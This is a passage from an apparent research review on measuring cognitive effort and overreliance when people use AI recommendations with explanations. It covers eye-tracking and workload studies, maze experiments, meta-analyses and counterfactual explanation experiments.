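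The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different piece of text. Treating the experiment's data as if they covered every possible case sets the benchmark too high, because the best policy can then pick whoever was right each time. Grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group tends to set it too low. The paper used the first method and confirmed its conclusions with the second. The benchmark also requires a value for every outcome, which is simple to assign when experimenters pay 50 cents for a right answer but much harder for a refused loan.

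### Ratings, times and signals from the body

None of these reliance measures shows how much effort a person put into a decision. Researchers have tried to measure effort in many ways, but most of these measures are also affected by other things.

| Measure | What it records | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | How demanding people say a task felt | A hard task and a hard-working person |
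| Single rating | One overall impression of effort or difficulty | The same, with no other answers to separate them |
| Decision time | Seconds between recommendation and decision | Scrutiny, confusion, slow reading, distraction |
| Clicks that open an explanation | The choice to open it | Careful reading and a glance |
| Secondary task | Speed or accuracy on a second task done at the same time | A demanding decision and a neglected second task |
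| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest, for how long and in what order | Checking, uncertainty, a crowded screen |
| Pupil size | Widening of the pupil, which increases with mental effort | Effort, emotion, changes in brightness |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Effort, tiredness, muscle movement |

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the standard questionnaire. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the six scales in pairs and choose which mattered more, and these choices determine each scale's weight. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings, a version known as Raw TLX. Others use only the mental demand scale, or combine it with one or two of the others.

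Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, chose Raw TLX, the unweighted version of the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, because the weighting burdens participants and there is little evidence that it adds anything. They also report criticism that the questionnaire predates modern digital tools and that researchers use it without being clear about what it measures.

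Averaging the six scales also mixes demand with effort. An officer who finds an explanation demanding (demand 80 out of 100) but skims it (effort 20) gets the same score as one who finds it easy (demand 20) but studies it closely (effort 80), if their other four ratings match.

A real reduction in workload may not improve decisions. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a language model they could question about factory data. The language model lowered perceived workload overall, though less on complex tasks. Accuracy was not consistently higher with either tool. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, published in September 2026, reports a similar mismatch among 22 people who made diagnoses with a conversational AI. Their average ratings of cognitive load ranged from 6.87 for a decision tree to 8.35 for a flowchart, with a table and highlighted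 text in between. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, although a sample this small could have missed a modest difference.

Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A 60-word explanation takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so people who take 15 seconds longer may have spent the extra time just reading it. Comparing the extra time on right and wrong recommendations helps. If people slow down mainly when the AI is wrong, they have probably noticed a problem, although those cases may also be harder for everyone.

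A click on "Show explanation" at least shows that someone wanted to see it, but it also matters what people open. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the AI less. A single "engagement" measure that combined both kinds of use would hide this difference.

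In a secondary-task experiment, a loan officer might decide on applications while pressing a key whenever he hears a tone. Slower presses suggest that the decision took more of his attention. But responding to the tones also takes attention, so it could lead him to accept AI recommendations he would otherwise have checked.

EEG can record mental workload throughout a decision without interrupting the person. Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues used it in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (2024), a laboratory experiment on when people can rely on AI appropriately. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (January 2026) combined EEG with questionnaires to compare experienced controllers with students while both groups used heatmap explanations. A workload index from EEG can show that a controller is working hard, but not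 whether she is thinking about the aircraft or struggling to read the heatmap.

Different measures of effort can give different results within a single experiment. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tested notices telling readers that AI had helped produce a news article. One-line notices led to longer fixations (periods when the eyes rest on one spot) and more jumps between them, but detailed notices did not. Neither NASA-TLX scores nor pupil size differed between the versions. Interviews suggested that the short notices left readers wondering what the AI had done. The additional eye movements may reflect effort too slight for readers to report, or curiosity that required no real effort.

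### How much pay people give up for an explanation

Cognitive effort discounting measures how much pay people would give up to avoid mental work. Experimenters offer a choice between a hard task for a fixed amount and an easier one for less, then adjust the lower amount until the person has no preference.

Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted the method in 2023 for the last of their five maze studies, which had 76 online participants.

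1. The participant solves some mazes with the AI, to learn what its predictions and explanations are like.
2. She chooses how to do the next maze. She can see only the AI's prediction and earn 100 credits for a right answer, or see an explanation as well and earn 50.
3. If she takes the explanation, that option pays less next time. If she turns it down, it pays more.
4. After five choices, the experimenters subtract the final rate from 100. The result is the number of credits she would give up for the explanation.

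Half the participants did this for easy and medium mazes, and gave up about 17 more credits for explanations in the medium mazes than in the easy ones (95% credible interval 5 to 29). The other half compared two formats in medium mazes and gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28). Both results fit the cost-benefit account.

100 credits were worth only 10 cents in medium mazes and 5 cents in easy ones. This difference in pay is unlikely to explain the first result, because people should have been more willing to give up credits in the easy mazes, where each was worth less.

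The published formula for adjusting the rate does not match its description as a binary search, which halves the range of possible values at each step. When a participant takes the explanation, the formula sets the next rate to the average of the current rate and the previous one, with zero as the starting "previous" rate. Someone who takes the explanation at 50 is therefore offered 25, and if she takes it again, the rate rises to 37.5, whereas a binary search would lower it to 12.5.

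The table shows a participant who chooses the explanation whenever that option pays at least 30 credits, so the explanation's true value to her is 70 credits.

| Choice | Offer with halving | Her choice | Offer with the printed formula | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Accepts | 50 | Accepts |
| 2 | 25 | Refuses | 25 | Refuses |
| 3 | 37.5 | Accepts | 62.5 | Accepts |
| 4 | 31.3 | Accepts | 43.8 | Accepts |
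| 5 | 28.1 | Refuses | 53.1 | Accepts |
| Final rate | 29.7 | | 48.4 | |
| Measured value | 70.3 | | 51.6 | |

Under the printed formula, someone who accepted every offer would end at about 33 credits, so the highest value the study could record would be about 67. The formula may be a misprint. If the software did follow it, the study understated how much people valued explanations, but both comparisons would probably still have the same direction, because every condition used the same rule. The paper is also inconsistent about the 100-credit option, which it describes in some places as working alone and in others as seeing only the prediction.

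The credits participants would give up for an explanation measure more than effort. Only right answers earned credits, so an explanation could be worth giving some up for because it made people more accurate. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 90% of the time with it. She then earns as much on average from 67 credits with the explanation as from 100 without it, so she could give up 33 credits even if she didn't mind the effort. Some participants also enjoyed the mazes and may have turned explanations down because they wanted to solve one themselves.

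### Where people look

Eye tracking comes closer to showing whether people use an explanation to check a recommendation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive-care doctors with eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation suite. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an invented AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctors could change their doses. The recommendation was safe for four patients and a dangerous overdose or underdose for the other two.

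The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear evidence that the explanations had helped doctors avoid bad advice.

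The study's design made the explanations unlikely to help doctors catch unsafe recommendations. For a given patient, the explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or not, so they contained no new clue to the error. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, so an experienced doctor might recognise one without reading the explanation. The study therefore shows that doctors notice alarming doses, but not whether a good explanation would help them catch a subtler mistake.

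Gaze data give stronger grounds for distrusting ratings. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how often they looked at them. The lowest-rated type, which listed influential cases from the AI's training data, scored 1.4. Yet doctors looked at it about six times as much as chance would predict for its size on the screen, more than any other explanation. They may have looked at it for longer because it had a lot of text to read.

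People tend to blink less when they concentrate, and brightness does not seem to affect blinking the way it affects pupil size. The doctors blinked 12.0 times a minute while looking at the patient, monitor and chart, and 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI's output, so they may have looked at the AI screen often without concentrating hard on it.

A later experiment measured checking more directly by counting how often people looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was right on 18 of them. Half the participants could click to open a card with instructions on which part of the image to inspect and what to look for.

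| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Switches of gaze between AI answer and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card increased switching more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, as expected if it helped people check. But the share of decision time participants spent on the X-ray hardly changed, and Han and colleagues do not treat the higher rejection rate as evidence of better diagnosis. They add that frequent switching can reflect uncertainty or a more demanding screen. The AI was wrong about the same six X-rays for every participant. Those images may have been harder to read, and the experimenters could adjust for this only roughly.

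Han and colleagues' click data show how a measure can favour one format. Participants counted as checking if they zoomed in on the X-ray or opened the card, but only half of them had a card to open. By this count, participants accepted wrong advice without checking in 37.5% of cases without the card and 31.0% with it. Some of that gap could come from people who opened the card but barely read it, so Han and colleagues treat the result as secondary.

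In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged whether 16 skin lesions were melanomas. They saw the AI's diagnoses first without explanations and later with highlighted regions and written reasons. The AI's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 86.5% on test images. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them, but they had already seen the same images and may have benefited from practice.

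| Average fixations per image | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues interpret the additional fixations when dermatologists disagreed with the AI as greater cognitive load. Disagreement may have made the dermatologists look harder, but they may also have found reasons to disagree because they were already doing so. The explanation also added things to look at, which could account for the higher numbers in the right-hand column. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly with and without explanations.

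Equipment affects the counts too. For dermatologists who saw no explanations and agreed with the AI, a webcam recorded an average of 8.2 fixations and a dedicated eye tracker recorded 19.4. These were different groups of people, but the gap is large enough to make comparing raw counts across studies unsafe. Eye tracking may also lead people to read an explanation they would normally skip, because they know their gaze is being recorded. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* asks whether researchers could find out which parts people look at without making them aware of the tracking, but leaves the question open.

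## Laboratory tests of explanations against a bare recommendation

Laboratory tests usually assign participants at random to see either the AI's recommendation alone or the same recommendation with an explanation. If the explanation helps people recognise bad advice, those who see it should accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones. Several experiments from around 2020 found no such benefit, and the average gain in accuracy across pooled results was close to zero. A set of maze experiments from 2023 showed that explanations can reduce overreliance, but under conditions that many real tasks do not meet.

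### Explanations that did not help

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) compared three groups: people who worked alone, people who saw an AI's prediction, and people who saw both a prediction and an explanation. Participants used real data to choose between two answers, such as whether or not a defendant would reoffend within two years. The explanations were rules, like the one in the loan example. Seeing a prediction tended to help, but adding a rule did not improve decisions further.

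Earlier papers had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI was better at the task than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so letting it decide alone would have raised accuracy more. In a study like this, anything that makes people accept more recommendations is likely to raise their accuracy, even if they never read the explanation.

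For their own experiments, published in 2021, Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI did about as well as people.

| Task | Cases per participant | AI accuracy | Accuracy of people alone in a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| LSAT questions with four options | 20 | 65% | 67% |

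The study recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and kept about 100 for each version of each task. Participants who judged reviews earned 5 cents for each right answer, plus a bonus of at least 50 cents if their accuracy was above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so they could not earn the bonus by copying it.

The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, which is more than a bare recommendation. Other participants also saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer, highlights for both possible answers, or an adaptive version that showed both sets only when the AI was less confident. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments in place of the highlights.

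On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the confidence figure and 88% when they also saw one-sided highlights. No format did significantly better than the confidence figure on any task. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, one-sided explanations tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and worsen it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Both the persuasion and the rules-of-thumb accounts predict this pattern.

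The result was different for book reviews, where one-sided highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less.

The adaptive version showed both sides for 25 of the 50 reviews, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended. But the AI was right about the other 18, so the extra doubt also led people to reject some right answers, and overall accuracy did not improve. Participants still liked the best adaptive explanations, in which a researcher had chosen the highlighted phrases. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those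 who saw only the confidence figure.

The LSAT result conflicts with the more recent one in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where participants who read a language model's explanations corrected more of its errors. Differences in the explanations may account for this. Bansal and colleagues wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length as those for right answers, and an argument of one or two sentences has few steps to check. The comparison groups also differed, because participants in the 2026 study saw no confidence figure.

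Explanations could still have helped. Guo and colleagues estimate that participants in a fake-review task and a sentiment task could have been roughly 10% to 15% more accurate than they were with only the AI's prediction if an explanation had led them to make full use of the text.

Showing people how the whole model works can make them worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with help from a model. They varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see its workings, then measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how far they departed from it and whether they noticed its errors. Participants who could see the workings had more trouble spotting large mistakes.

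One possible reason is that following a calculation takes attention away from the case itself. A loan officer adding up points might not notice that an applicant's income has an extra zero. The house-price model was also more accurate than its users. In Bansal and colleagues' summary, people missed the true price by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, while the model alone missed by $200,000.

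### Pooled results

Four meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, show how typical these findings are. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compare people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) and *AutoAnalysis* (2026), both by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, compare people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

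| Meta-analysis | Data | Comparison | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | Explanation or AI output only | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Haag, 2026 | 68 comparisons, 7,706 participants | Explanation or AI output only | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | Person with AI or the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 97.7% |
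| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 171 effect sizes, 54 experiments | Person with AI or the better of the two alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 93.8% |

The effects are in standard deviations so that researchers can combine results from tasks with different scoring. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance in sampling participants cannot explain.

An effect of 0.09 is very small. On the beer reviews, participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so an effect of this size would have raised accuracy by about half a point, or one more right answer in 200 reviews. Haag found an effect of 0.52 for AI advice with explanations compared with no AI help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

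Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as how it assigned people to groups and how many participants it excluded from the analysis. The effect was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk and 0.28 in those with the highest. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

An average near zero could include large effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The effects seem to vary less in Haag's larger collection. When he removed five unusual results out of 68, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the pooled effect barely changed. Most of the experiments therefore found that explanations have a small effect on accuracy, while a few had quite different results.

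Haag also compared explanation formats and found an effect of 0.11 for feature explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), but the formats may still not work equally well. The confidence interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which includes both a modest harm and a modest benefit. Haag suggests that a format may suit one task and not another, in which case pooling across tasks would hide differences between formats.

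The meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues counts a confidence figure as an explanation, while Haag's counts AI advice with a confidence figure as advice without an explanation. Both measure accuracy, but neither calculates an average effect on overreliance.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people did with AI between experiments that included explanations and those that didn't. They suggest that researchers give the question less attention and instead study how to divide work between people and AI. However, their analysis mostly compares different experiments, which may also differ in their tasks, AI systems and participants.

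The 2026 meta-analysis has the same weakness but points the other way. It covers generative AI, and AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The gain is relative to people working alone, so it includes the benefit of the recommendation itself. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result is a reason to run experiments on explanations from newer systems, but it doesn't show that explanations caused the larger gain.

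People's own skill may matter more than the explanation. The 2024 paper describes an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

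### Mazes in which explanations worked

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit account with mazes, because they could change the difficulty without changing anything else about the task. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was right. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

The experimenters simulated the AI by deciding in advance which exit it would recommend. In the first three studies, it was right exactly 80% of the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so neither blindly accepting nor blindly rejecting the AI's recommendations was a good strategy. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and received $4 for about 20 minutes. They practised alone and then with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. In the main test, they received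 no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

The AI could explain its answer in several ways.

| Format | What participants saw | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path | A coloured line from the start to the recommended exit | The line crossed a wall |
| Written path | Directions such as "left, up, right" | The directions led through a wall |
| Incomplete path | A coloured line | The line stopped after crossing the wall |
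| Error-marking path | A coloured line | The line turned blue after crossing the wall |

Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw bare recommendations and half also saw highlighted paths. Within each half, 85 people did 30 easy and medium mazes, and 85 did 15 hard ones. Study 2 compared 170 new participants, who used written paths, with the people who had seen highlighted paths in Study 1.

Study 3 used only hard mazes and added 16 people who saw incomplete paths and 15 who saw error-marking paths. It compared them with the earlier groups, for a total of 286 participants. Study 4 had 114 new participants, who did hard mazes with either bare recommendations or highlighted paths. Each earned $0.01 per right answer in one half of the test and $0.50 in the other.

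The paper reports its results as coefficients from statistical models, not as percentages. The coefficients appear to be differences in log-odds, since one credible interval runs to about 154, and two percentages can't differ by more than 100. The last column of the next table illustrates them by giving the share of wrong recommendations that a participant who accepted 50% in the first condition would accept in the second. The experimenters did not observe these rates.

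| Study | Mazes | First condition → second condition | Coefficient (95% credible interval) | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Bare recommendation → highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| 1 | Medium | Bare recommendation → highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| 1 | Hard | Bare recommendation → highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| 2 | Medium | Written path → highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
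| 2 | Hard | Written path → highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| 3 | Hard | Bare recommendation → incomplete path | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) | 3% |
| 4 | Hard | $0.01 → $0.50 per right answer | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |
| 4 | Hard | Bare recommendation → highlighted path | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 8% |

Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, and Study 4 found the same effect with new participants. The paths also made people more accurate in those mazes. Lower overreliance doesn't guarantee better accuracy, because someone who sees the highlighted path cross a wall and rejects the AI's answer can still pick the wrong exit from the other three.

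Overreliance was about the same with written paths as with bare recommendations at every level of difficulty, although the written paths contained the same information as the highlighted line. To use the written directions, participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves. The result also counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting, since written paths did not increase overreliance.

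Overreliance was 0% with the error-marking path, but only 15 people saw this format, each with about three wrong recommendations. A group that small could produce a zero even if as many as 18% of people would accept at least one wrong recommendation. The format is also closer to a warning than an explanation, and an AI that could detect where its route broke the rules would have no reason to recommend that exit.

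Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the hard mazes in a separate model and did not directly test whether the effect was larger there than in the medium mazes. The estimates for the medium and hard mazes were in the same direction, and their credible intervals overlap widely, so the study provides only limited evidence that the effect depends on difficulty.

The easy mazes also left little overreliance for explanations to reduce, whether or not those explanations saved any effort. People with bare recommendations overrelied much less in easy mazes than in medium ones, by 3.97 on the same scale. Someone who accepted half of the wrong recommendations in medium mazes would accept about 2% in easy ones.

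Another weakness of Studies 2 and 3 is that they compared new participants with people tested earlier, who may have differed in how carefully they worked. Study 4 avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to explanations, which makes groups alike on average, and by having each person experience both levels of pay.

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to matter less to people with a high need for cognition, who might check the AI anyway. They found no sign of this in the hard mazes. A later analysis of the medium mazes did show the expected pattern, but they had not planned it in advance.

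### From mazes to other tasks

In these mazes, a wrong recommendation always came with a path that broke a visible rule. Vasconcelos and colleagues call such explanations "perfect" and chose them so that poor explanations would not confuse the results. They note that SHAP values and similar explanations give only a rough idea of how a model works and may not show whether its answer is right.

The loan officer is in that position, because if the system overestimates the risk that an applicant will default, the points in his feature explanation still add up and nothing on the screen shows a broken rule. The maze results should apply better to tasks where errors are visible, such as checking a sum or confirming that a contract contains a quoted clause.

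Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried a more ordinary task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers preregistered two studies of this task, publishing their plans in advance. When no large effect appeared, they stopped both studies with far fewer participants than planned and did not report the numbers.

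Vasconcelos and colleagues later concluded that five paragraphs had not made the task hard enough, because people could skim for keywords. Some participants' comments support this. Among those who did the hard version without explanations, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The researchers also say that they had at first misunderstood their own theory. They had expected explanations to increase the effort of an easy task, but should have expected only that explanations would not reduce it.

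Studies that stop early cannot show that an effect is absent, and the skimming explanation is reasonable. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they also suggested that the medium mazes were not hard enough. If researchers can attribute every failure to an easy task, the theory is hard to disprove. A stronger test would measure how long people take to do a task alone and to check an explanation, use those times to predict where explanations will help, and then run the experiment.

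Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because judging reviews was too easy and the LSAT arguments were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither experiment measured the effort of checking separately from the effort of doing the task.

### Simulated AI, paid participants and fixed error rates

Experimenters who simulate the AI can show everyone the same advice, choose how many recommendations are wrong, and change only the explanation. If people randomly assigned to see highlighted paths accept fewer wrong recommendations, the paths are very likely the cause. With a real AI, a new explanation method often comes with a new model, which makes different mistakes.

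This control also removes clues that people use in practice. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. A real system often makes more errors on some kinds of cases, and an officer who uses it for a year has time to notice this, unlike a participant in a 20-minute experiment. He may learn that it misjudges self-employed applicants. He could then check those files and accept the AI's recommendations on the others, with or without explanations.

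The 2024 meta-analysis included simulated systems as a separate type of AI and found that the type of AI was related to how well people did with it. The 2026 meta-analysis left out experiments in which researchers only pretended to have a working AI, so its finding on explanations does not include experiments like the maze studies.

The participants' pay is another limit. In the first three maze studies, participants received the same $4 whether or not their answers were right. In Study 4, offering 50 cents per maze changed their behaviour, so the amount of overreliance in an experiment depends partly on the money at stake. A loan officer has more at stake than these participants, but also more files to get through. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention doctors who said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and wanted evidence that the tool worked.

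Online participants may also respond to AI differently from other people. In the 2026 meta-analysis, they gained less from it than others did, although the 2024 one had found no significant difference. Small changes to the screen also affected results in pilot studies for the maze experiments, where the experimenters added a progress bar, gave the AI a name or stated how accurate it was. The rate at which a group accepts wrong recommendations is specific to one interface and pay scheme, so a difference between two groups who see the same screen is more trustworthy.

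The error rate may be the hardest feature of these studies to generalize to everyday use. Participants in the first three maze studies got a wrong recommendation in one maze out of five, and had already learned during practice that the AI made mistakes. A system that is correct 98% of the time makes one error in 50 cases, so someone using it might work for days without seeing one. None of the four studies deliberately varied the AI's accuracy, so they cannot show whether people would keep tracing the path to the exit when 49 out of 50 paths are correct. If the cost-benefit account is right, many people would stop tracing it.

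## Experiments with counterfactual and contrastive explanations

The maze explanations reduced overreliance because people could see that a path to the wrong exit crossed a wall. A counterfactual explanation gives no such clue, since it can describe the system accurately even when the recommendation is wrong. It could still reduce overreliance by making people think harder about the case, but Haag's pooled estimate was too imprecise to show whether it does. Individual experiments conflict, partly because some counted the AI errors people accepted, while others measured how well people understood the AI, how much they trusted it or how hard they found the task.

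### How a program finds a counterfactual

A program looks for a counterfactual by altering a case until the AI's decision changes, while keeping the altered version as close as possible to the original. Researchers often use DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), an open-source library from 2020. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, describe an adapted version of its search:

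1. The program starts with a set of altered copies of the case.
2. It changes some of their values at random, within permitted ranges, and swaps values between copies.
3. It runs each copy through the AI and gives the copy a score.
4. It keeps the best copies and repeats the process until it has enough counterfactuals, the scores stop improving or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

A lower score is better:

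*score = penalty + sum over all inputs of (weight × size of the change ÷ range of the input)*

The penalty is 0 if the AI's decision changes and 100 if it doesn't. Dividing by the range lets the program compare pounds of debt with months in a job. The loan applicant owes £9,000 and earns £30,000. Suppose debts in the bank's data span £50,000, incomes span £100,000 and every weight is 1.

| Altered copy | AI's decision | Penalty | Distance from the original | Score |
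|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owes £8,000 | Refuse | 100 | 0.02 | 100.02 |
| Owes £7,500 | Approve | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Owes £8,200 and earns £33,000 | Approve | 0 | 0.016 + 0.03 | 0.046 |
| Earns £36,000 | Approve | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The program would report the debt of £7,500. That answer depends on dividing each change by the range of values in the data, a choice that neither the applicant nor the loan officer sees. If debts in the data spanned only £20,000, the same £1,500 change would count as 0.075, and the program would report the higher income instead.

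The smallest change by this measure may be impossible, such as a shorter history of home ownership, so designers restrict the search. In a house-price experiment, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026, *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*) did not let the program change a house's postcode, energy efficiency or status as a monument, and required at least one bathroom and 30 square metres of living space. DiCE can also favour varied counterfactuals over near-duplicates.

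Even a feasible change may not be the one a person would think of. When people explain an event with a counterfactual, they tend to change something within someone's control. In one of Byrne's examples, a woman misses a prize because she picked the envelope with the harder sum. People tend to say she would have won if she had chosen the other envelope, although more time or a pen would also have helped.

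The program also cannot account for circumstances outside its data. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants acted as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had rejected for an internship, and chose which courses each student should take before reapplying. Some participants saw a counterfactual and others saw a list of the features that had counted most. Both groups' students were accepted at similar rates. But when the suggested courses were slow to complete because of the timetable, which was not in the algorithm's data, plans based on counterfactuals led to later acceptances. Most participants with counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted and gave less thought to how long it would take.

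This suggests that people may treat a counterfactual as advice and follow it too closely. It differs from overreliance in the usual sense because the algorithm had already made its decision and nobody had to accept or reject it. Upadhyay and colleagues count more than 350 proposed algorithms for generating counterfactuals, but Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing such methods include any evaluation with users.

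### Therapists, students and stroke patients

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) report that adding counterfactuals to feature explanations greatly reduced overreliance. Seven therapists, with about 13 years of experience on average, and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They judged either how fully the patient completed the movement or whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning back.

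Each participant made eight judgements with each of two versions of the system, in random order. They first answered from the video alone, then saw the AI's score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. One version showed a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three most important features. The other added sentences to the same chart describing how those features would have to change for the AI to give a different score. For example, smaller values for shoulder and elbow movement would have changed the score from "full range of motion" to "limited".

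The AI was a neural network trained on data from real patients. Lee and Chew chose eight cases for each condition so that the AI was right on three and wrong on five. The 17 participants therefore made 136 final decisions in each condition, 85 on cases the AI got wrong and 51 on cases it got right.

The paper's main reported result, a 21% reduction in overreliance with counterfactuals, is the net gain in right decisions (29 out of 136), which combines two opposite changes.

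| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 fewer of 35 | 28 fewer of 50 | 39 fewer of 85 |
| Right outputs rejected | 6 more of 21 | 4 more of 30 | 10 more of 51 |
| Right decisions | 5 more of 56 | 24 more of 80 | 29 more of 136 |

By the usual definition, overreliance fell by 46 percentage points (39 of 85) and underreliance rose by 20 percentage points (10 of 51). The headline therefore understates the drop in overreliance and does not show the rise in underreliance.

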